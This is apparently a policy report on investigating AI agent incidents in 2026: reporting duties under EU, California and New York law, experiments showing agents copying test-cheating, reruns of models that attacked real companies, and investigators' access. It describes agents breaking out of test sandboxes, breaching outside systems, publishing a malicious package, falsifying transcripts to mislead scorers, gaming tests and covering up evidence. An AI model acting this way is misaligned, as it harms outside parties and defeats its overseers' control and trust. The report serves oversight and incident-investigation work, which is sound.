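The table applies the laws to the Hugging Face breach and three other events. In the Anthropic intrusion, Mythos 5 published a malicious package that 15 real systems installed. In the near miss, which took place at OpenAI on 4–5 July, a week before the breach, agents gained administrator control of an internal software store. The New York column shows how the act would apply if it were already in force.

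| Event | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | Disputed; OpenAI reported it | No, according to the state | Probably not |
| Malicious package in an Anthropic test | Disputed; Anthropic informed EU officials of its intrusions | No | No |
| 20 visa applications | No | No | No |
| Agents' takeover of OpenAI's software store | No | Probably not | Probably not |

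At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, said that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. A spokesperson for the office added that SB 53 was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Nobody died or was injured, and no estimate of the damage comes close to a billion dollars, so only the law's clause on deception could have applied.

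SB 53 excludes deception only in tests designed to bring it out. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, although KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. METR later found that agents had put false entries in their transcripts to mislead the program that scored them, which a lawyer could argue was deception aimed at the developer's controls. The state's answer is probably still right, because it would be hard to show that these small, easily recognised entries made a catastrophe materially more likely. But Snow gave that answer 16 days before METR published its finding, and the state has not explained publicly how it read the clause.

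The malicious package is an easier case under California law because it injured nobody and the model was not trying to deceive Anthropic. Under EU law, the question is whether the package did serious harm to property. That seems unlikely because the registry automatically removed it.

The visa applications fail every test, since even a generous reading of "serious harm" would not cover 20 incomplete forms that nobody processed.

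The takeover of the software store also falls outside the EU definition, because it harmed nobody outside OpenAI and caused only an outage inside it. As a signatory of the Code, OpenAI should still have considered the takeover when assessing its own risks. It would count as an incident under California law only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in a way that indicated a risk of catastrophe, and no published account of those two days describes such deception.

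Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the bar in the state laws. The search for further cases found at least 15 events that fit its case definition for unauthorised action. California's definition captures none of them, which gives it a sensitivity of zero. The legislature was not trying to count unauthorised actions, so this does not mean the law failed on its own terms, but a state that wants to track such events cannot rely on it.

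### Whether OpenAI owed the EU a report

OpenAI notified the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. JURIST's *European Commission tightens oversight on AI companies to combat deepfakes* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed EU officials about unauthorised cyber activity by their systems. It is unclear whether the law required either company to do so.

The argument against a duty to report is that the breach may not have caused any of the outcomes listed in Article 3. It caused no death or injury and did not disrupt critical infrastructure. Copying private code was a serious intrusion but not obviously serious harm to property. The clause on fundamental rights might apply if the agents had taken personal data, since data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. However, Fischer and Presta note that most of the reported attacks exposed no personal data.

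Under the Commission's guidelines, however, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches. The guidelines are not binding, so a court could disagree with them. OpenAI had also signed the Code, which sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. If that category covers agents that break into another company, OpenAI should have reported the incident by about 25 July, five days after it learned that the agents were its own.

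Lawyers and Commission officials also disagree about whether the Act applies to tests at all. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers quoted in October in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) argued that this exemption covers both companies' incidents. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports Commission officials' reply that the exemption no longer covers a test once it affects people outside the laboratory. The exemption fits the unreleased research model behind most of the agents better than it fits GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells.

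The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the intrusions. The Office had judged the documents that the companies supplied voluntarily to be insufficient. By early December the Commission was preparing formal proceedings that could open that month or in January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). Officially, it said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. The proceedings might not concern reporting, because the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

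OpenAI's other incidents raise the same question. In the spring its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to exchange messages. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, confirmed a report from OpenAI but would not say when the Commission received it. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says OpenAI did not report the wiki. Both articles seem to rely on the same remarks by Regnier. Outsiders cannot check which is right because incident reports are confidential.

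Euractiv also established that OpenAI had filed no report on RubyGems, a public software registry. Independent researchers said that OpenAI's agents had targeted the registry in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used it for harmless tasks and that the company could not confirm any attempt to exploit flaws.

Hennis suggests why a company might report an event such as the wiki takeover when the law probably does not require it. The Code states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which makes filing less risky. OpenAI had also just promised to disclose more, and a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad that week. These motives are reasonable, but they depend on the circumstances at the time, so a regulator cannot rely on them to get an accurate count of incidents.

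### The federal process since October 2026

The United States has no federal law that clearly requires AI companies to report such incidents. The White House began to build a reporting process in October, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and the false police tip. According to Hoefer, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers that they must report any incident with their models at once and promptly repair any damage it caused. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.

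A few days later the task force held its first formal meeting and gave Emil Michael, the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, the job of designing a channel through which companies can tell federal officials about hacks, breaches and similar events. One day after that, three agencies published voluntary practices for incidents that happen while developers train and evaluate advanced agents. They were the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

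The practices cover "control incidents", meaning significant uninstructed actions that breach an operator's limits, and near misses that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Companies can share information about both with the three agencies. Companies that follow the practices also preserve evidence, keep logs that agents cannot easily tamper with, reconstruct what happened, look for root causes and strengthen their controls before restarting a system. These measures, especially the logs, would have helped an investigator of the Hugging Face breach.

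Applied to the four events in the table, this definition gives very different results:

- The Hugging Face breach clearly qualifies.
- So does the takeover of OpenAI's software store, because the definition does not require any effect outside the company.
- Hoefer thinks that the visa applications look much like a control incident.
- The malicious package is harder to classify. A misunderstanding had left the internet open, so Mythos 5 did not have to break through a barrier to reach it, though it did go beyond the fictional target it had been given.

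An epidemiologist would question the definition of a control incident because it excludes events in which an attacker's hidden instructions were the main cause of an agent's behaviour. Companies can therefore apply the definition only after they have some idea of the cause. That may take weeks, and sometimes the evidence does not exist. A company could avoid the problem by reporting every significant uninstructed action and adding the cause later.

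None of this creates a legal duty. The practices are voluntary, and Michael was assigned to design a process, which is not yet a rule. The task force said "must", but no statute requires compliance. Six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September, a voluntary commitment to four layers of controls and audits. A company that depends on the government's goodwill may well comply anyway.

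The binding powers come from laws other than the reporting rules. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids breaking into computers, but a prosecutor has to prove intent, which is difficult when nobody told the agent to break in. Duball reported in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September and served a subpoena at the beginning of October. In November he sued the company, alleging that a lack of safeguards had led to the breach, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). Three months earlier, the state had found that OpenAI did not have to report the breach.

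### High and low thresholds

California's high threshold has a sensible purpose. Reporting requires staff time and legal advice from a company, and an authority that receives too many reports may overlook the important ones. The EU unit that enforces the rules for advanced models had 36 people when its powers took effect, according to The Next Web. If developers had to report everything their software flagged, the 9.2 million transcripts from Anthropic's first scan alone would amount to about 256,000 per person in that unit.

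Nobody proposes a threshold that low. METR's list of AI incidents has 44 entries, slightly more than one for each member of the unit. Even if all 44 had happened in a single year, the office would receive less than one report a week. The events of 2026 therefore give little reason to worry about volume, provided the law requires reports only of events that a person has checked, not raw alerts. Including near misses inside companies would raise the total, but nobody outside those companies knows by how much.

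A high threshold also works against California's own aims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks so that later laws can be better. It adds that California will have to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Unless developers volunteer more than the law requires, the state's first summary in 2027 could omit every break-in of 2026. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. An absence of reports would not show whether companies are complying, because a company with nothing to report would also file none.

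OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024.

The argument for a low reporting threshold is that warnings often come before harm. OpenAI had three warnings before its agents entered Hugging Face on 11 July. The table shows when a report on each warning would have been due if the law had covered it.

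| Warning at OpenAI | Due under a 72-hour rule | Due under a 15-day rule |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May: staff see agents using a message board and reaching the internet | 29 May | 10 June |
| 27 June: alert traced to an ExploitGym test | 30 June | 12 July |
| 5 July: agents found in control of the software store | 8 July | 20 July |

All three reports would have arrived before the break-in under a 72-hour rule, but only the report on the May sighting would have arrived in time under California's 15-day deadline. With that deadline, a lower reporting threshold would therefore have lost most of its benefit.

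Even a prompt report might not have prevented the breach. OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the message board in June and let the test continue. An official reading a short summary would probably have seen less danger in it than they did. The AI Office could not have compelled OpenAI to act before August.

Other developers might have gained more from an early warning. Anthropic checked its own tests only after OpenAI announced the breach in July. If it had learned in May that another company's agents were getting onto the internet during tests, it could have checked two months earlier, before the worst of the summer's incidents. But a confidential report to California or Brussels would not have reached Anthropic. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU has no duty to combine the reports it receives or to share them publicly. A low reporting threshold helps other developers only if somebody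 passes the warning on, which is part of what GovAI recommends.

A lower threshold would also give companies less discretion over what to report. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI discovered that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, then waited a month before emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had entered three companies' systems, and did so only when The Wall Street Journal asked. A rule requiring notice of any confirmed entry into someone else's system would have covered both events without requiring anyone to judge how serious they were.

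Anthropic's intrusion of January 2026 would have gone unreported until August under any threshold, because nobody at the company had found it before then. A lower threshold would also lead to some incorrect early reports. OpenAI still cannot confirm what its agents were trying to do at RubyGems, so a report in May might have described an attack that never took place.

Public health agencies accept errors of that kind. Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations counts an unknown cause as a reason to notify, but none of the three AI laws has a similar provision. In KQED's report, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode AI, made a related comparison to a California producer that withdrew its lettuce that summer over an outbreak of cyclospora, an intestinal parasite, although investigators had not yet confirmed that the lettuce was the source.

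## Testing causes: comparing and rerunning AI agents

Neither METR nor OpenAI published a comparison with agents that had never seen the message board, so it is unclear whether the board made agents more likely to attack Hugging Face. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes a series of experiments from November 2026 that make this kind of comparison for a milder offence, cheating on programming tests. The experiments test whether agents cheat because they have seen other agents do it.

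### Cheating on a test that honest code cannot pass

Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests for its code. One test expected a wrong answer, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade code written to recognise particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

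Vaid ran 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, a total that counts some agents once for each round they worked. About 80% of the agents used GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid preregistered each experiment, recording the design, the number of agents and the predicted result in advance. A program flagged submissions that likely involved cheating. Language models then read every flagged submission and a tenth of the others, without knowing what each agent had seen.

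In most of the experiments, agents could open a shared record of their teammates' code, and Vaid decided what that record contained. Medical researchers assign patients to treatments at random because patients differ from the start, but the agents in each of Vaid's comparisons were fresh sessions of the same model. Most conditions also used the same 14 problems, six times each. If agents in one condition cheated much more often, the likely reason was what Vaid had shown them.

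Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In new teams, whose record was still empty, 33% of agents cheated in the first round. Vaid traced most of that increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Of 68 agents working alone that read this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that did not read it. These groups differ in both the sentence and the team, but agents working alone without the sentence also rarely cheated, so the sentence is the likelier cause.

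### What a risk ratio of 22 means

For the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, with no label showing whether the system had accepted it. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, a risk ratio of 22.

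That ratio would show spread if the two groups differed only in their neighbours. But neighbours also share a problem, a model and a set of instructions, and any of these could make them all cheat independently. Suppose two networks have 1,000 agents each and neighbours have no influence. Half the agents in the first network cheat on their problem, and none in the second cheat on theirs. In the first network, an agent's chance of having at least one cheater among six neighbours is 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98.4%.

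| | Agents | Cheated | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one cheating neighbour | 984, all in the first network | 492 | 50% |
| No cheating neighbour | 16 in the first network and 1,000 in the second | 8 | 0.8% |

The risk ratio is over 60, even though nothing has spread. Within the first network, the rate is 50% in both groups, so the ratio is 1. An investigator can therefore avoid this error by comparing only agents that had the same problem.

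All of the agents in Vaid's networks used GPT-5.6 Luna and had the same rule against cheating, so neither the model nor the rule can explain the gap. The problem the agents worked on might explain part of it. There were two problems, and none of the 3,055 agents on the second one cheated. If the 2% includes those agents, it is lower than it would be for the first problem alone.

Some agents cheated even though the planted agent could not have reached them. On the first problem, 11% of agents cheated in the first round after the planted cheat, but the planted agent had only six neighbours, about 3% of the agents Vaid was observing in each network. Vaid suspected that some agents cheated because they saw honest code fail, and tested this separately. Of the agents with six honest teammates whose code had failed, 14% cheated. When the record was empty, none of 155 agents cheated in teams of seven,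 and 2 of 159 did in teams of 256.

The best evidence for spread comes from experiments in which Vaid planted the record, so that the agents' behaviour did not determine which of them saw a cheat. The table shows these experiments alongside the comparisons in which the agents' behaviour did determine this. All figures are for GPT-5.6 Luna.

| | Cheated after seeing a cheat | Cheated without seeing one | Risk ratio |
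|---|---|---|---|
| Networks, no labels | 44% | 2% | 22 |
| Teams that built their own record, with labels | 94% | 4% | 23.5 |
| Planted record, with labels | 96% | 44% | 2.2 |
| Planted record, no labels | 64% | 6% | 11 |

The last row combines two separate experiments, so it is only a rough comparison. The results for both planted records show that seeing a cheat makes an agent more likely to cheat. The ratio of 2.2 looks small only because 44% of agents cheated without seeing a cheat, so it could not have exceeded 2.3.

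The second and third rows also suggest that the problems a team shares affect how often its agents cheat. Agents that had seen no cheat cheated 4% of the time in teams that built their own record, and 44% of the time when Vaid planted the record. Teams in which nobody had cheated were probably working on problems that gave them little temptation to cheat, so the gap between 94% and 4% overstates the effect of seeing a cheat.

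### Approval and example

A cheat in the record could influence an agent by suggesting that the team tolerates cheating or by showing how to do it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, and 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat still cheated. Approval evidently matters, but if an operator marks bad work as rejected and leaves it in a shared folder, other agents can still learn the method from it.

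The influence lasted longest within a single conversation. Vaid gave agents a second problem with a blank record. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat during the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those whose first record was also blank. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Restarting agents between tasks might therefore limit the influence.

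Results also depended on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 runs and reported the faulty test in every one. Since results vary this much between models, and every task was a programming problem, Vaid's figures cannot show how many agents joined the attack on Hugging Face because of the message board. They do make it more plausible that some did.

### Three kinds of cause

Investigators need a list of suspected causes before they can run a comparison. Ezell and colleagues adapted their list from methods for investigating human error in fields such as aviation.

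| Kind of cause | Examples | Most useful records |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, training methods, the developer's standing instructions, the software around the model | Technical documentation, logs of changes, logs from the surrounding software |
| Contextual factors | An unclear task, a faulty tool, false or malicious information | The user's request, pages and files the agent received, tool versions and error messages |
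| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice | Written reasoning and actions, with the time of each |

"Cognitive" here describes visible mistakes and does not imply that an agent thinks as a person does. These errors are the last step before the harm, and system and contextual factors make them more likely.

Suppose an office asks an agent to order 10 boxes of paper. The supplier now sells paper in pallets of 40 boxes, and the agent orders 10 pallets.

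- **System.** A recent update may have made the model less likely to ask before buying, or the surrounding software may have no spending limit. The investigator needs the log of changes and the software's settings.
- **Context.** The supplier's page may mention pallets only in small print. The investigator needs a copy of the page as the agent received it, because the supplier may since have corrected it.
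- **Cognitive error.** The agent may have overlooked the word "pallet", taken it to mean a box, noticed the difference and ordered anyway, or decided on one pallet and typed 10. Its written reasoning may show which.

More than one of these can be true. If the reasoning never mentions pallets, the agent probably overlooked the word, but investigators cannot tell from the transcript whether the agent would also have missed it before the update or with a clearer page.

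### Running the model again

An AI investigator, unlike an epidemiologist, can test a suspected cause by repeating the event many times and changing one condition. For the paper order, the results might look like this:

| Condition | Wrong orders in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 30 |
| Page states clearly that a pallet holds 40 boxes | 5 |
| Original page, but the model as it was before the update | 28 |

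The unclear page accounts for most of the errors. The update made little or no difference, since a gap between 30 and 28 could easily be chance.

Anthropic reran its models from transcripts of their intrusions. In one intrusion, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. Investigators restarted the model from that point in the transcript and gave it different evidence.

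| Change to the transcript | Runs in which the model acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | About 69% |
| A registration record showing a business several years old | About 67% |
| A banner on the company's system saying that access was not permitted | About 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model had already recognised that it was. Evidence that the model lacked permission reduced the attacks by two-thirds, and most of the remaining attacks only read information. To prevent a repeat, developers should therefore state which systems an agent may access, as well as which ones are real.

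Mythos 5, which published the malicious package, responded differently. When it was about to commit to that plan, stronger signs of a real network raised the share of runs in which it said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead in about 45% of runs with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the network was live stopped it from uploading the package by its original route, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

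Developers can also search and change a model's training, which has no real equivalent in a study of patients. Anthropic used language models to search Mythos 5's training and found that in about 0.025% of episodes, the model had excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its surroundings were simulated. To test a possible remedy, researchers took a half-trained copy of the model and gave it more tasks that teach a model to respect limits, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task is impossible. This copy had a median score of 2 on a scale of biased reasoning from 1 (best) to 10, compared with 4 for the released model. Anthropic had also penalised the released model for unnecessary questions, so the extra tasks may not be the only difference between the two.

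OpenAI suspected that its agents in the Hugging Face breach had learned to break rules because training had sometimes rewarded them for it. In another experiment, Anthropic tested eight of its production models in a simplified simulation of the attack, and none of them attacked. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in grading attacked in 38% of runs. This supports OpenAI's suspicion, although the experiment used Anthropic's model and training, not OpenAI's.

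Investigators may know which condition changes a model's behaviour without knowing the model's motive. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on what it calls model forensics, distinguishes a mistake, in which a model causes harm without realising it, from misalignment, in which a model knowingly acts against the user's wishes. A simple block on destructive commands may prevent a repeated mistake, but a model that wants to run those commands will look for a way around the block.

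The essay illustrates this with Kimi K2 Thinking, which sometimes bypassed a check on its code instead of fixing all the errors the check had found. Researchers predicted that if the model was avoiding work, it would bypass the check less often when there were fewer errors, and it did. They then let the model choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. It chose a narrower review no more often after bypassing the check than after fixing every error, so the researchers concluded that it was lazy and that there was no substantial evidence of misalignment.

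### How a rerun can mislead

A model's output is partly random, so the same model can act differently on the same task. If an agent gets the paper order wrong in 30% of runs, all five reruns will be correct about 17% of the time (0.7⁵). Observing rarer behaviour takes many more reruns. In one of Anthropic's intrusions, a research model stopped when it recognised a real company, but it did so in only 5.5% of reruns from that point. An investigator would need 53 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing it stop at least once.

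Rerunning an agent from just before the harmful act saves time, since the original runs lasted 10 hours or more. But the model then inherits the transcript up to that point, and may continue what it was doing. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems it was allowed to touch, the model stopped in 90% of runs if the reminder was the last thing it had read, and in 40% if it had taken three more turns after that. A rerun that starts late in the transcript is better evidence of why the model continued than of why it began.

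A model may also recognise that an investigator is testing it, which can make it look safer or more dangerous than it is. Apollo Research (2026) warns that a model capable of deception could behave well in tests and differently in use. UK AISI likewise advises caution about its own results on sabotage, partly because models increasingly notice tests. In Anthropic's replication of its incidents, recognising the test probably made Mythos 5 look more dangerous. The model did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 simulated runs, but in every one of those harmful runs it correctly described the network, or the people in it, as fake. One remedy is to make tests more convincing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated tasks that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use.

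Sometimes investigators cannot rebuild the original conditions. They need at least the full transcript and a copy of the agent's files from the time, according to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*. Even then, a website the agent visited may have changed, and investigators should not let the agent attack a real company again. Anthropic had another model invent the responses of outside systems, which allows the run to continue but may reveal that it is a simulation. Incidents with many agents are harder to recreate. Sidhu and colleagues note that the memory systems agents use may not let investigators trace what happened. To replay the Hugging Face breach, investigators would have to reproduce the messages among about 1,200 agents, each of which might act differently the second time.

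None of this is possible if the developer withholds the model, as OpenAI did with the research model behind most of the breach.

### What outside investigators would need

METR published its own proposal, *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, while the Hugging Face breach was still in the news. METR's *Updates* lists it under 28 July 2026. The Decoder describes two groups of questions that a thorough investigation should answer.

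The first group concerns what happened:

- Which models took part, under what conditions, and with which safeguards?
- How did the agents' reasoning develop?
- Did they deceive people or work together?
- Would they have done something worse in other circumstances?

The second concerns the cause:

- Did particular training runs reinforce the behaviour?
- Did it appear suddenly or unexpectedly?
- Would the developer's planned remedies deal with the cause?

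Investigators can answer much of the first group of questions from transcripts and interviews with staff. But to find out whether agents would have gone further, they have to run the models in similar situations, and METR asks for access to every model involved. For the second group, METR wants to search the training data with AI classifiers, for example to count how often similar incidents occurred during training. It would also like developers to retrain a model without part of the data and see whether the behaviour disappears. A full investigation could take weeks or months, so METR suggests a quicker one first to establish the basic facts.

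OpenAI allowed METR (2026) three short visits and gave it a growing set of transcripts, but excluded questions about training. Anthropic has since agreed to more. For its four intrusions, it signed an eight-week agreement that both sides can extend, and it allowed its employees to share confidential information. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that in October the company gave METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as its employees.

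Developers have reason to worry about security, because every outsider with such access gives attackers another way in. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public models and had later probed its systems. It believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's staff have also found new weaknesses in OpenAI's and Anthropic's internal monitoring, and these findings could help an attacker as well as help the companies improve the monitoring.

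Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the material that would explain a model's behaviour may also help a competitor build one. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that competitors could use these details to speed up their own work. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's conclusions depended on it. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing but cannot check the conclusions themselves.

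Ezell and colleagues suggest that outside investigators work on the developer's premises or through a special interface that gives them limited access to the model. This would reduce the risk of theft but would not settle what the investigators may publish. A developer could also run the experiments itself, following a design the investigators had published beforehand. Its training data would then stay inside the company, but the investigators would have to trust the developer to follow the design and hand over every result.

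## What AI incident investigation lacks, step by step

METR could read transcripts at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies agreed. In an outbreak, doctors and laboratories must report listed diseases, and the health department can investigate a restaurant or hotel without the owner's consent. The table follows CDC's 13 steps and shows who carries out each one for disease and, as of the end of 2026, for AI.

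| Step | For disease | For AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare for field work | Health departments and CDC, with trained staff | METR and company teams, case by case | No standing team with agreed terms |
| 2. Establish that there is an outbreak | Health departments, from earlier counts | Companies, from their own records | No expected level to compare with |
| 3. Verify the diagnosis | Doctors and laboratories | The company that ran the agent | Victims often can't tell whose agent it was |
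| 4. Construct a case definition | The investigating agency | Each company, database and legislature separately | No shared definition |
| 5. Find cases systematically | Health departments, through hospitals and laboratories | Companies search transcripts; volunteers search the news | Nobody can search across companies |
| 6. Describe the cases | Health departments | Companies and METR | No combined line list |
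| 7. Develop hypotheses | Epidemiologists | Company researchers and METR | Small |
| 8. Test the hypotheses | Epidemiologists | Mostly companies, by rerunning models | No exposure figures; outsiders seldom get the models |
| 9. Refine and test again | Epidemiologists | Mostly companies | Outside inquiries may end too soon |
| 10. Compare with other evidence | Laboratories and inspectors | Companies and affected organisations | No clear duty to keep records |
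| 11. Control the source | Health departments, by order if necessary | Companies; the EU AI Office can require measures | No US agency with a similar power over AI models |
| 12. Maintain surveillance | Health departments and CDC | Companies' monitoring and public databases | Nobody outside checks that fixes work |
| 13. Communicate the findings | Health departments and CDC | Companies and METR | Companies can redact outside reports |

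Some of these gaps matter little, because company researchers have plenty of hypotheses and can rerun a model many times. The most serious gaps concern case definitions, records, exposure figures, the right to investigate and the follow-up on fixes.

### A shared case definition

US health departments all use the same definition of a measles outbreak, which Goodman and colleagues give as three or more cases linked in time and space. States can therefore compare their outbreak counts. For AI, *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that, as of July 2025, there was no consensus on what counted as an incident, and the federal guidance of October 2026 has since added the term "control incident".

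Without a shared definition, even a careful reader can misjudge what happened. *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident monitor, has an AI-generated summary that treats break-ins by OpenAI's, Meta's and Anthropic's models as one event. The summary names Hugging Face as the main target, so a reader could easily conclude that all three companies' models had attacked it, when only OpenAI's had.

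A shared definition would not have to cover every AI incident. Health agencies write a separate definition for each disease. Developers and regulators could likewise start with one kind of event, such as an agent's unauthorised action on an outside system, and revise the wording once a year. Investigators could still use a broader or narrower definition for a particular inquiry.

Sidhu and colleagues distinguish definitions from taxonomies, which sort incidents by cause or type of harm. Several taxonomies can coexist because people use them to answer different questions. Conflicting definitions are more of a problem because definitions determine who has to report what.

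### A duty to preserve records

Some AI incidents are discovered long after they happen. Anthropic found its January intrusion in August, and it found the visa application from May around the beginning of October. By default, the company had kept customers' inputs and outputs for only 30 days. If it had applied the same limit to its own tests, it would have lost the record of the January intrusion about six months before anyone looked for it.

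The reporting laws do not clearly specify which transcripts of internal tests a developer must keep, and the federal practices for preserving evidence are voluntary. State attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve documents in August, but by then the agents' software environments had reset, erasing some records of what the agents had done.

Investigators need more than transcripts. Sidhu and colleagues also list records of design decisions, safeguards, approvals and how staff pass on concerns. From such records at OpenAI, investigators might learn why on-call staff let the June test continue, which no transcript of an agent can show.

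Developers also have to protect the records from the agents. METR argued in October that companies should protect the tools that record agents' behaviour as they protect critical security systems, because AI models have begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. A sensible minimum would be to keep a copy of the records that agents cannot reach or change. Such a copy would have settled most of the doubt about the altered transcripts in the Hugging Face breach.

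The main drawback of keeping more records is the risk to privacy. Sidhu and colleagues warn that researchers can sometimes re-identify people in data from which a company has removed names. This is a good reason not to keep every customer's conversations for years, but a much weaker reason not to keep records of a company's own tests. A law could require developers to keep test transcripts for several years, and customers' transcripts only when someone has reported or detected a possible incident.

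### Exposure figures

AISI published the number of test runs for each model, but companies have mostly reported incidents without giving enough detail about the runs that had none.

The missing figures could change what investigators conclude about Irregular, the firm that built the tests in which all four of Anthropic's intrusions happened. Suppose that its tests were no riskier than anyone else's and that the four incidents were independent. If Irregular had built half of the comparable runs, the chance of all four intrusions occurring in its tests would be 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If it had built nine-tenths of them, the chance would be about 66%. Investigators would have reason to look closely at Irregular's methods if its share were half, but almost none if it were nine-tenths.

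Anthropic could work out the real share from its own records. For agents in everyday use, developers could count tasks by type, such as filling in forms or writing code, without revealing what any customer wrote.

If companies object that competitors could use these totals to judge how their business is doing, they could give the totals to a regulator in confidence, and the regulator could publish only the rates. California already goes further with self-driving cars by requiring companies to report their test mileage every year.

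### A standing team with a right of entry

CDC has run the Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS) since 1951 to train field investigators while they help state and local health departments. It usually takes 50 to 80 new officers a year, including doctors, nurses, veterinarians and scientists. Each serves two years, so there are roughly 100 to 160 officers at a time. Robert Craven, who answered the call from Philadelphia in August 1976, was an EIS officer. Goodman and colleagues report that more than 70 training programmes worldwide follow the same model.

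Outbreak investigation teams are in place before an outbreak starts. When a case of Ebola reached Nigeria in July 2014, epidemiologists quickly investigated in the field with the health ministry. Goodman and colleagues think this may have helped avert a much larger disaster, given the size of Nigeria's population.

EIS officers have limited legal authority of their own. The Public Health Service Act authorises the federal government to investigate the causes of disease and directs it to help states control infectious ones, but gives them no general right to enter a business or read a patient's file. EIS officers normally come when a state asks and rely on the powers of that state's health department, which typically include inspecting premises, obtaining medical records and closing a place that is making people ill.

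METR has similar skills for AI, but no equivalent of the health department backs it. The company under investigation has to invite METR, whereas CDC did not need the hotel owners' permission to investigate in Philadelphia.

| Body | What it may demand | What depends on consent |
|---|---|---|
| EIS | Nothing on its own; it relies on the state's powers | The state's invitation |
| METR | Nothing | Access, time and the publication of confidential material |
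| Government AI institutes in Britain and the United States | Nothing, unless another law applies | Access to companies' models and records |
| EU AI Office | Documents, information and access to models for evaluation | Help beyond those powers, such as a long stay in a company's offices |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Only what their contracts allow | Their appointment, the scope of their work and what they publish |
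| State attorneys general | Documents, by subpoena | Little, though a company can contest a subpoena in court |

#### METR at Anthropic

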